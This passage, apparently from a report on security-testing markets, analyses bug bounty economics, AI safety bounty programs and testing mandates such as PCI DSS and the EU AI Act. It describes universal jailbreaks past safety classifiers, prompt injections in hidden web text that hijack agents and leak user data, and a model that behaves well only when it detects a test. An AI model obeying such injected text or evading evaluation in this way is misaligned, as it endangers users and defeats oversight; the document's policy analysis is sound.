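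Irregular income was the most common source of stress in the interviews. One hunter described going weeks without finding anything as "kind of depressing". Five said the uncertainty kept them from hunting full time, including one who thought it could bring in over $150,000 a year. That would be unusual, since 90 of the 115 people in the larger survey who reported their yearly bounty income earned less than $30,000. But more than half of the 159 people surveyed spent ten hours a week or less on bounty hunting. The survey probably understates unpaid work, because Akgul and colleagues found most participants through published reports and so largely missed anyone who tried bounty hunting, found nothing and quit.

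The platforms' own numbers make the crowd look bigger than it is. In 2020 HackerOne claimed to represent more than 600,000 hackers. A reporter for CSO, a security trade publication, had two of the accounts in that total, one long forgotten, and Rice said 9,650 users had submitted reports. A small group does much of the valuable work. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) describes prolific hunters who move across many programs and report the most critical flaws, which pay best.

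Defenders of bounties reply that bounties let in people the security industry would otherwise have ignored. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It* argues that consulting and in-house jobs often require business skills, a particular education or living in the right place, while bounty hunting doesn't. The survey supports this, since 64 of the 159 hunters lived in South Asia and 53 had no education beyond high school. But 147 were men, so bounties seem to have lowered some barriers much more than others. Hunters also valued what they learned almost as much as the money, and some liked having no deadlines.

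Both sides can be right, because Ellis and Stevens object to the terms of the work and don't deny that bounties take in a varied workforce. A student in India may reasonably prefer uncertain piecework to no access to the industry, while a company that relies on such students for years could afford to hire some of them.

### Do higher prices bring more flaws?

Economists measure how sellers respond to price with the elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the quantity supplied divided by the percentage change in price. If bounties rise by 100% and researchers then report 20% more flaws, the elasticity is 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means the number of flaws reported grows faster than the price.

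Sridhar and Ng made the first academic estimate of how strongly bounty hunters respond to higher bounties. They used more than 50,000 valid reports from 2014 to early 2020, taken from the records of HackerOne, where Ng worked. They found a price elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In their main results, doubling a program's average bounty was associated with about half a report more per month, compared with the four that the median program received. They concluded that hunters work largely for reasons other than money, such as experience or altruism, and that small companies can therefore get good results from modest bounties.

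That conclusion seems at odds with a survey of hunters by Akgul and colleagues, who turned the ratings into a score for each benefit. Dividing one benefit's score by the sum of its score and another's estimates how often a hunter would rank the first above the second. Money scored 0.191 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80% of the time. But hunters can care a great deal about money and still be unable to find more flaws when the price goes up.

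Sridhar and Ng also thought their estimate was probably too low, because they had no data on how serious the flaws were. A company may also raise its bounties because it is receiving few reports, which would make higher pay look less effective than it is. They adjusted for a program's age, but that may not be enough to correct for this.

Google provided a better test when it raised its rewards in July 2024. Rewards in its main program had barely changed since 2013. The top reward, for flaws in the systems with the widest impact (Tier 0), rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported in 2023 and 2024. "High merit" in the table means Google's reviewers marked the report as exceptional.

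| Flaws | Number per month, before and after | Average pay, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 (+37%) | $1,507 to $4,175 (+177%) | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High severity or above | 9.9 to 15.3 (+55%) | $2,292 to $7,558 (+230%) | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 to 4.7 (+211%) | $5,064 to $13,017 (+157%) | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For high-severity flaws, dividing 55 by 230 gives 0.24, so Google got about a quarter of a percent more flaws for each percent it added to the average payment. The same division gives 1.34 for high-merit reports, but there were so few of them that the interval is wide and includes both a weak response and a very strong one. The estimate for Tier 0 is higher still, at 7.24, with an interval from 2.20 to 32.44. The Tier 0 increase was about three more flaws a month.

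The overall figure of 0.21 is close to what Sridhar and Ng found on a different platform in earlier years. Total supply hardly responds to price, but the supply of the best findings may respond a lot, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. HackerOne's program managers had similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care least about price and the best hackers care more.

It is harder to show that the higher rewards caused the increase. The evidence is strongest for Tier 0 flaws. Reports of these jumped around the month of the change but didn't rise significantly in two other Google programs that had kept their rewards the same. The monthly averages for high-severity flaws and for total reports also rose, but Wang and colleagues found no clear jump in July. Google also launched a separate bounty program for its cloud products that October, with its own publicity. When Wang and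 colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the increase in the total disappeared, while the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit flaws remained. They couldn't check what exploit brokers were offering or how many flaws existed to be found. They ended their analysis at the end of 2024 because other companies then raised their rewards and AI tools began to flood programs with reports.

Average pay is also an imperfect measure of price because it rises when people submit more valuable flaws. At Google, it rose 230% for high-severity flaws, slightly more than even the top reward did. In the two comparison programs, it rose 76% although the posted rewards didn't change. The true elasticities could therefore be quite different from those in the table.

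After Google raised its rewards, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a few of them were unusually productive, and researchers who already worked on Google's products found more of the top flaws than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to notice, so extra money doesn't change what they do. Professionals do respond to higher rewards, and some of the new ones may have come from other companies' programs, in which case those companies lost some of what Google gained.

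### Researchers who move on

Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public bug bounty programs on HackerOne and found that a new program typically gets a burst of reports in its first weeks. The rate of discovery then falls roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the rate in the tenth week is about 40% of the rate in the first.

They also calculated the payoff a researcher can expect from staying with one program. The chance of reaching a kth flaw there falls as k^−1.85, while the total reward from k flaws grows as k^1.40. The expected payoff is the product of the two, so it shrinks as k^−0.45 and at the tenth flaw is about a third of what it was at the first. For a researcher who works across many programs, the same calculation gives an expected payoff that grows slowly, as k^0.19. The calculation leaves out the effort of searching, for which they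 had no data, but it explains why it makes sense for a researcher to keep switching programs.

New bug bounty programs may draw researchers away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programs received fewer reports in months when more new ones launched. Sridhar and Ng objected that the number of reports could instead affect the number of launches, since companies might join HackerOne because existing programs were getting plenty of reports. They tried to correct for this by using the number of recent data breaches in the news, which might push companies to start a bounty regardless of how many reports other programs were getting. After the correction, they found no statistically significant effect of new programs on reports to existing ones.

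Their objection doesn't show that older programs keep their reports when new ones launch. If companies joined when reports were plentiful, new programs would tend to coincide with more reports, which would hide a loss rather than create a false one. The estimated loss in Sridhar and Ng's own data grew after the correction, but it became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Sridhar's earlier Stanford thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, had concluded that new programs reduce reports to existing ones. The evidence leans toward Maillart and colleagues, at least for public programs. Private programs may keep a steadier group of researchers.

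### What bounties leave unsearched

A company that offers a high enough price can get skilled people to look at the systems it cares about most, but it can't count on them to keep looking. Sridhar and Ng found that a bug bounty program in the oldest quarter by age received at least two and a half fewer valid reports a month than one in the youngest quarter, other things being equal. Some of that decline is good news, because the easy flaws are gone, but the rest may be due to hunters leaving.

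Raising one price can also draw attention away from other targets. After Google's increase, the share of reports about Tier 2 systems fell by about half. Google may have been happy with that trade, since those systems matter less to it, but attackers don't choose targets by a company's bounty prices or stay within its program's scope. One hunter told Akgul and colleagues that adversaries "just hit the target", and wanted to be able to do the same.

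A study of the Chromium and Firefox bounty programs showed that outside hunters, the companies' own staff and attackers found noticeably different kinds of flaws. This supports having a bounty, since outsiders catch flaws that employees miss, but it also means that hunters weren't concentrating on the flaws attackers used. The study recommends paying hunters more to look for those flaws and steering them toward development versions, where a company can fix a flaw before most users receive it.

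In Sridhar and Ng's data, financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies outside finance, retail, medicine and government. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, has suggested that some hackers report a flaw only when the bounty is more than they could make from it illegally. Flaws in banks are easy to turn into money, which may explain the gap. Banks may also have better security, and the number of reports isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

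Moussouris makes a more basic objection. She argues that a flaw is usually a symptom of something wrong in how a company writes software, and that only large companies have the resources to find and fix the cause. Sridhar and Ng tried to test this. They reasoned that if she were right, large companies would receive fewer reports, because each one would lead to wider repairs. They found that large companies received very slightly more. But large companies also have more software to attack, and the study did not measure scope, so the result is weak evidence either way. A bounty pays the hunter for the individual flaw, and the company decides whether to look for its cause.

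## What bounties for AI failures pay for

In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors proposed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that AI developers try "bias and safety bounties". These would pay outsiders for finding harmful behavior in an AI system, as bug bounties pay for finding security flaws in software. Twitter ran the first well-known one in the summer of 2021. Users had complained that its automatic photo cropping favored white faces, so Twitter released the cropping code and offered $3,500 for the best demonstration of harm. Bogdan Kulynych won by altering artificial faces until the model rated them more worth showing, which tended to make them slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Twitter had little to lose by inviting criticism because it had already largely stopped using the tool.

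In late 2022, OpenAI held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and gave 20 of them $500 each in credit for its services, according to *AI Safety Bounties*, an assessment written in the first half of 2023 by the research organization Rethink Priorities. One researcher thought that no entry had taught OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and mostly blamed the contest's design. In August 2023, about 2,200 visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked chatbots from eight companies in 50-minute turns. They earned points for set tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret.

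OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the standing bounty it opened in 2023. In its 2024 rules, it explained that these issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It sent anyone who had got the model "to say bad things" to a feedback form and paid nothing for these reports.

### The programs open in 2026

OpenAI has since partly changed its policy. The public safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March pays mainly for failures of agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. For example, it would pay for finding a web page with hidden text that makes a visitor's agent hand over private data. The bounty still pays nothing for ordinary jailbreaks, but OpenAI buys a few through a private biology program, which OpenAI (2026) made permanent in July.

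SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reported in March that the top safety reward was $7,500. In November, OpenAI raised the maximum for ordinary security flaws to $172,000, including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). If skilled hunters go where rewards are higher, as they seem to have done at Google, few will work on the safety program.

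Anthropic pays for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different questions. The jailbreaks must get past its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* gives accepted hunters a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the protected model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak in 2024 and now offers up to $35,000.

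Google and Microsoft pay for reports of what an attacker can do to someone else. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's program in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. The program directs complaints about a model's answers to the feedback button in each product. They argue that the button records the model version and context that engineers need. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues as out of scope. But a prompt injection that changes a victim's account qualifies, because Google pays for the effect. Exceptional reports can earn $30,000, according to heise online's *Google*.

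Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* also pays up to $30,000, for attacks such as running one's own code on Microsoft's systems. It pays at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", in which an attacker changes the model's response to a request without changing the model. Microsoft may also refuse to pay for a real flaw if it is already investigating a broad fix for that type of flaw.

Mozilla's 0DIN buys flaws in other companies' models, much as iDefense once bought flaws in other companies' software. According to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, it turns validated submissions into test prompts and detection tools, which it sells to corporate security teams. Gray Swan, a security startup that tests models for frontier developers, runs contests on a website called the Arena. The largest offered $300,000 for hijacking agents with hidden instructions, with prize money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind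 and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). That contest stopped adding scenarios on November 2, though the Arena still runs beginners' challenges. The other programs below have no announced end date.

| Program | Pays for | Leaves out | Top reward | Who may enter | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks | $7,500 in March 2026 | Public | With OpenAI's permission |
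| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Everything else | $50,000 | By application | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Ordinary software flaws, which have their own program | $35,000 | By application | Banned without consent, even after a fix |
| Google, AI products | Altered accounts, stolen data, stolen models | Jailbreaks, alignment issues | $20,000 before bonuses | Public | After reasonable notice |
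| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws that affect other users' security | Harmful content, leaked system instructions | $30,000 | Public | Under its coordinated disclosure policy |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks, leaks, hijacked applications | Some topics, depending on the model | $15,000 | Anyone without ties to Mozilla or the model's maker | By 0DIN, usually after a fix |
| Gray Swan, public Arena | Hijacked agents, in the 2026 contest | Entrants who leave an agent unsupervised | Share of $300,000 | Public | Non-disclosure agreement in private contests only |

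Few of these companies say how much they have paid out. In the first year that Google rewarded people for reporting flaws in generative AI, it received just over 140 reports and paid a little over $50,000 (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). About one in six reports led to a fix, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. An invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 brought in more than 70 reports and cost Google over $400,000 (Google, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*), or very roughly $5,700 per report, compared with $360 in the first year. A few invited specialists seem to have found far more of what Google wanted than the open program had, although Google may also have paid more generously at the event.

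OpenAI's public safety program had rewarded only six reports by about the middle of 2026, and its recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique of these schemes, suggests that OpenAI's products may be robust, that too few people may know about the program, or that OpenAI may be stingy. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects.

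### One jailbreak report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) pays researchers for finding a prompt that gets GPT-5.5 to answer five dangerous biology questions. A single prompt, entered in a fresh chat, must get answers to all five without setting off OpenAI's moderation system.

OpenAI first has to check that the report is valid. If the prompt works on any one question 80% of the time, and the five results are independent, it works on all five in about 33% of attempts (0.8^5). The researcher could honestly submit a recording of a perfect run, and a reviewer who tried the prompt once would probably see it fail on at least one question.

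Google's reviewers have had trouble reproducing failures even from well-written reports and clear videos. Closely related models can respond differently, and a failure can vanish and come back as engineers adjust the model. Brown and Jaycox say that a reviewer who can't reproduce a problem doesn't know whether the report is wrong, the reviewer is making a mistake, or the failure happens once in a hundred tries. The reviewer would have to run the prompt about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred failure at least once.

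OpenAI's public safety program deals with this by requiring prompt injections to work at least 50% of the time, but even that is hard to check. If a reviewer runs an attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that the threshold is far too high, since a terrorist needs a jailbreak to work only once. The objection is even stronger for prompt injection. If a million agents visit a page with hidden text that fools one agent in a hundred, the text will hijack 10,000 of them. The 50% rule is a reasonable way to limit reviewers' work, but it doesn't measure danger well.

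If the reviewer does get all five answers, they must then decide whether the finding is new. Suppose another researcher reported a prompt last week that uses the same trick with a different cover story. With ordinary software, two reports are usually duplicates if one patch fixes both. But retraining a model may stop both prompts, only one, or both and an unrelated third. Google gave this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks, because it couldn't write a fair rule for duplicates when only the first reporter gets paid.

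OpenAI's terms mostly avoid the problem by paying the full reward for the first prompt to clear all five questions. A prompt can therefore win even if it closely resembles an earlier one that cleared only four. 0DIN instead splits the bounty for a flaw of medium or higher severity among people who report it within seven days of the first submission. For a low-severity flaw worth $500, the first three reporters would get $500, $250 and $100.

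Bounty programs also have to judge severity. A model's answer to a dangerous question can be confident but vague or wrong, and a reviewer needs to know biology to tell. Anthropic uses an internal rubric to grade how detailed and accurate answers are, and pays on a sliding scale at its sole discretion. Because the questions are written in advance, nobody has to debate whether the topic is dangerous enough. Without preset questions, the ratings are loose. Under 0DIN's terms, a jailbreak may start anywhere from low to high severity, which could mean $500 or $5,000. 0DIN's *Program Scope* gives a range of $500 to $1,000 and excludes some topics for particular models, such as illegal drugs for Claude. 0DIN does let a researcher send a short summary first, and replies with a likely price within three business days.

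The researcher in this example gets $50,000, double what OpenAI offered before July 9. If the prompt had cleared only four questions, OpenAI could have paid less or nothing. OpenAI would also have had discretion over the payment if the researcher had used several different prompts to clear every question, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $10,000 for doing that with ten questions. A prompt that worked only on GPT-5.5 would have earned nothing if the researcher had waited until July 28, when the program covered only GPT-5.6.

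A comparable jailbreak of Claude could earn up to $35,000 from Anthropic. Judging by its price list, 0DIN would pay at most $1,000, and Google and Microsoft would pay nothing for one against their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic can offer large sums because they chose one subject, wrote the questions and defined what counts as success, much as Pwn2Own's organizers did for browsers. The differences in payment have little to do with how dangerous each jailbreak is.

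None of this guarantees that a flaw will be fixed. Brown and Jaycox say that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that stopping them all may be impossible. Anthropic has a better chance of fixing flaws in its filters, because it can update them without retraining the whole model. OpenAI's public program will consider flaws outside its listed categories only if they come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which excludes many of the hardest problems.

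### Who else learns of the flaw

Google says of its bounties, "we buy bugs, not silence", and asks only for time to fix a problem before the researcher publishes. Anthropic forbids its bounty hunters to disclose jailbreaks without consent, even after it has resolved them. The ban also covers the questions, the details of the filters and the names of other participants. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement too.

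Secrecy is easier to defend here than it was for most software flaws. A working universal jailbreak for biology could help someone do great harm, and a company may not be able to tell when it has fully fixed one. But the same jailbreak may work on a competitor's model, and secrecy keeps the competitor from hearing about it. Rethink Priorities also warned in 2023 that bounties give people a reason to keep quiet about alarming examples they would have found without a bounty and posted where policymakers could see them.

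In 2025 Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, including Bugcrowd's founder Casey Ellis and Google's Jaycox, proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would report AI flaws in a standard format and follow common rules of engagement. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to punish good-faith testers. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to every company the flaw may affect, including those that build products on someone else's model.

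The case for sharing is good, and strongest for hijacked agents, since many companies build agents in similar ways and need to know what to defend against. It is weaker for biology jailbreaks, because a central store of them would be an obvious target for theft and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A coordinator could describe the weakness without sharing the working prompt, though some recipients would then struggle to test their own models.

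0DIN already does a little of this for money. It tries to notify the affected company and gives application makers up to 120 days before it publishes a flaw. If the flaw is in a model, 0DIN waits to publish until it decides that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models. That could take a very long time for jailbreaks, and meanwhile 0DIN's paying customers can get tests based on such findings.

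### Which risks bounties reach

Rethink Priorities thought safety bounties were worth trying and put the cost of a well-resourced trial at up to $500,000. It expected them to help less than bug bounties because developers can't fix AI systems as quickly as other software. Its researcher concluded from conversations with people who test models that a single report would rarely make a system safer. Bounties seemed more likely to help by producing enough reports to show which kinds of attack were most common, and by bringing new people into the field.

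Some evidence supports the hope about new people. The best performer in Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling chatbots, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges and certificates. It has a commercial interest in promoting them because it invites top performers to work on its tests for clients.

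Bounties currently work reasonably well for finding ways to hijack agents, steal data and bypass filters on dangerous biology, because an outsider can cause each failure on demand and show it to a reviewer. They do much less to find bias, which the 2020 proposal named first but none of the four developers lists as something it pays for. They are also badly suited to harm that builds up over months of conversation with one user, since no hunter can reproduce that in a fresh chat.

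These bounties also mostly don't cover a model's own misconduct. Google excludes alignment issues. OpenAI might pay for a report of an agent doing something harmful unprompted, if the hunter can show "plausible and material harm", but a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test would be hard to catch this way. Hunters can't test models that a developer uses only internally unless the developer gives them access.

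Rethink Priorities' preferred design would have covered some of this. An independent organization or a government would define dangerous abilities, and members of the public would earn up to $1 million for showing that released models had them. None of the programs in the table works this way. OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology programs are closer to Rethink Priorities' third choice, in which a developer invites trusted hunters and may keep their findings secret. The author also doubted that bounties would stay worthwhile as models improved, because people searching for dangerous behavior might cause it. The author recommended reviewing that risk every year.

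## How rules and contracts created steady demand for tests

A company can close its bug bounty at any time, and it can postpone a penetration test when money is short if nobody outside the company is waiting for the results. When a test is mandatory, the company must show a bank, an auditor or a customer by a set date each year that the test took place, even if nobody at the company is worried about hackers.

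### The payment-card standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, covers businesses that store, process or transmit card data. It is enforced mainly through contracts. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard, but the card brands and banks decide who has to comply. Visa's *Account information security program and PCI Protect cardholder data* explains that Visa holds a shop's acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments, responsible for the shop's compliance. If the shop doesn't comply, Visa can charge the acquirer, which must pay and may not claim that Visa imposed the charge on the shop. The acquirer can protect itself by writing penalties into its contract with the shop.

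Visa may waive the charge after a data breach if a forensic investigation finds no evidence that the shop was out of compliance before or at the time of the breach. The bank and the shop therefore have a good reason to keep records of every test. They also have some reason to do the work properly, since a forensic investigator can examine the systems as well as the paperwork.

The current version of the standard, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024. The PCI Security Standards Council invited comments on it in June and July 2026 to prepare the next version (*Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1*). Suppose Green Clothing, the retailer with six shops, has to meet the full standard. The council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires it to pass a quarterly scan of its internet-facing systems and have yearly penetration tests from outside and inside its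 network. Because it relies on firewalls to separate the tills from everything else, testers must also check that separation every year. A company that handles card data for others must have such separation checked every six months.

Any significant change to the systems requires another penetration test. If Green Clothing replaces its till software in March and rebuilds its network in October, it may need three tests that year.

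At a company's first assessment, the standard requires only one recent passing scan, provided the company has a written policy of scanning every quarter and a rescan shows that it has fixed the flaws. From the second year on, the company must have passed a scan at least every three months, so one that bought its first scan to get through an assessment becomes a regular customer.

The council controls who performs the scans more strictly than who performs the penetration tests. Only a vendor on its approved list may do the quarterly external scan, which is cheap and automated. Companies can meet many of the standard's other requirements in their own way if they show that the result is as good, but not this one. A penetration test takes more skill, yet the tester needs only to be "qualified" and organizationally independent. An employee can do it if they don't answer to the people whose systems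 they are attacking. The council suggests looking at a tester's certifications and experience but requires neither, and testers don't need its approval.

This is probably because a scan is easier to standardize, since it produces a pass or a fail. The council writes that a penetration test "is not truly a 'test'" because it has no such outcome.

An assessor then checks whether the company complied. For the penetration test, the assessor reads the company's written testing method, the scope of work and the latest results, and interviews staff about the tester's qualifications and independence. The method must cover the whole boundary of the card network, attacks from inside and outside, and a minimum list of application flaws. The assessor also checks that the company fixed the exploitable flaws and that a tester confirmed the fixes. The company may use its own risk assessment to decide how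 urgent each fix is.

The assessor does not repeat any of the attacks. The council warns that a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester and shouldn't count in the company's favor, but none of the steps it lists for assessors involves judging how hard the tester tried. An assessor might still object to an empty report, but otherwise the company can use it as its evidence for the year.

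### Who the card standard leaves out

Discover Global Network's *Validation Reporting Requirements* calls for the largest merchants, those at the top level, to have an on-site assessment by a council-qualified assessor, while merchants one level down fill in a questionnaire about themselves. Because these smaller merchants judge their own evidence, the mandate probably constrains them less.

An online shop that hands its whole payment process to another company can use the shortest PCI DSS questionnaire, which doesn't require penetration testing, according to CompliancePoint's *PCI DSS v4.0 Vulnerability Scanning and Penetration Testing Requirements*. Until version 4, it didn't require external scans either. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Resource Guide Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors* says the council added them because attackers were breaching these shops "at alarming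 rates". So thousands of small shops began buying scans, but not penetration tests, which many could hardly afford.

Visa also lets merchants skip the annual proof of compliance if at least 75% of their transactions go through chip terminals or certain kinds of encryption or tokenization, which make stolen data much less useful. Visa still expects these merchants to follow the standard. The exemption makes sense for Visa, which wants less fraud and has no particular interest in how many tests anyone buys.

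The standard has also spread demand to suppliers. A cloud provider whose customers share machines could forbid testing because one customer's test might disrupt the others. Since March 31, 2025, the standard has required such providers either to let customers test promptly or to show them evidence of an equivalent test. Many will find it easier to buy one test a year and send every customer an edited copy of the results.

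### SOC 2 and the purchasing department

Many businesses ask their software vendors for a SOC 2 report to learn whether their data will be protected, even if the vendor never handles payment cards. In the report, an accountant assesses whether the vendor has suitable security controls and, in the fuller "type 2" version, whether those controls worked throughout a set period. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria.

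SOC 2 does not require a penetration test. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) mentions penetration testing once in its criterion on monitoring, as one of several kinds of evaluation that management might use, alongside internal audits and outside certification. It appears there as a "point of focus", a suggestion for applying the criterion, and the AICPA states that auditors need not assess whether a company has addressed each point of focus. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria.

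Companies buy the tests anyway, mainly because of their customers. In *SOC 2 Reports and Penetration Tests*, DeKock (2024), an accountant who specializes in these reports, explains that SOC 2 does not require a penetration test but a customer's contract might. DeKock says that a SOC 2 report and a penetration test are the most common final requirements for closing a deal with a large customer. A supplier with a large sale at stake is unlikely to refuse a test on the grounds that the AICPA's criteria make it optional.

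Auditors also add some pressure to test. According to the accounting firm Moss Adams' *Do I Need a Penetration Test for SOC Compliance?* (2026), auditors may record a missing test as a gap or ask for another control that gives similar assurance. A missing test doesn't automatically block the report. But in several type 2 audits, companies couldn't prove that a meaningful test had taken place within the audit period, and the auditors concluded that the companies hadn't fully met the criteria. Some companies had to rerun their tests in a hurry, which delayed the report by weeks or months and stalled customer contracts. A test from the previous year is of little use because each new report covers a new period.

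Both accounts come from firms that gain when companies prepare more thoroughly for audits, and DeKock wrote with help from a penetration-testing company. The accounts are still believable on this point because the firms admit that the test is optional, even though saying so doesn't help them sell.

Cyber insurers are a weaker source of demand. Their application forms ask about security measures, sometimes including penetration tests, and an insurer may charge more or refuse cover if the answers are unsatisfactory. Insurers pay for breaches, so they have a stronger reason than purchasing departments to care about the quality of a test, but they usually have only the applicant's form to judge it by.

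### What a rule can specify

Testing mandates differ widely in what they require. A rule can specify that a test must take place, how it is done, who does it, or what the company must do about the findings. PCI DSS covers all four, but unevenly. It sets precise dates for tests but only outlines the method, includes few requirements for the tester's skill, and leaves the company to rank the findings. A SOC 2 customer often wants only a recent report from an outside firm. Some bank regulators go much further and supervise the test itself.

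What a rule specifies affects what buyers look for. If it sets only the date of a test, the cheapest test that produces a report is enough to comply. Rules about method make it harder to pass off a scan as a penetration test. Rules about the tester can keep out people who are unqualified or too dependent on the client, though they also reduce the supply of testers and raise prices. Rules about findings are most directly connected to security, but they can also tempt a company to prefer a tester who finds less, because the company must pay to fix whatever the tester finds.

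### AI rules in late 2026

The table compares the main rules, codes and standards for AI testing in the same way, with PCI DSS and SOC 2 included for reference.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a test happen? | How? | By whom? | What happens to findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | In force through contracts | Yearly and after significant changes | Written method with minimum coverage | Qualified and organizationally independent, possibly an employee | Company fixes flaws by its own risk ranking, then retests |
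| SOC 2 | Voluntary, but customers demand it | No | Company decides | Company decides | Management tracks weaknesses |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Yes, including adversarial testing | State-of-the-art, standardized protocols | Developer may do it | Developer must mitigate systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Yes | Rigorous and reproducible | Developer and independent outsiders, with two exceptions | Developer applies its own risk criteria and keeps records for regulators |
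| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Developer must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk | Developer decides | Developer must disclose outsiders' role | Developer publishes a summary |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect January 1, 2027 | Much as in California | Developer decides | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US framework | Voluntary | Government may get early access | Unpublished | Government | Unpublished |
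| Paris Call | Signed November 2026, not binding | Outside testing "where appropriate" | Not specified | Outsiders | Signatories share alerts about serious incidents |
| AIUC-1 | Voluntary certificate | At least quarterly | Listed types of failure | Outside specialists | Auditor reviews them for the certificate |
| ISO 42001 | Voluntary certificate | No particular test | Company decides | Company decides | Company corrects failures to meet the standard |

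The EU has the strongest of these rules. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but it only became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, order fixes, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

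The Act doesn't require outsiders to do the testing, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, comes much closer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes its terms. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models for systemic risk and give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the outside assessment if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as another one, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

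The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is also stricter than PCI DSS about who counts as independent. It defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, while PCI DSS lets a retailer use its own employee. On a strict reading, even an outside firm that earned half its income from one developer would be hard to call independent. Few firms test frontier models and few developers hire them, so regulators may have to decide how strictly to apply the definition.

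The Code calls for evaluations that are accurate in the test setting, are a fair guide to behavior outside it, and give consistent results when repeated. The ways it suggests to show this include large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and precautions against training the model on the test questions. This is closer to a scientific standard than to PCI DSS's list of systems to cover, and it is much harder for an official to check.

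The Code leaves the developer to write its own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, much as PCI DSS leaves a retailer to rank its own security flaws. If a risk is unacceptable by those criteria, the developer may not simply go ahead. The developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and show it to the AI Office on request. A retailer has to keep its penetration-test results for only 12 months. The developer has to publish only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

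California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses third parties. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer could comply by saying that no outsider took part. But a developer that breaks its own published promises faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which makes a voluntary promise of outside testing harder to drop quietly. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely.

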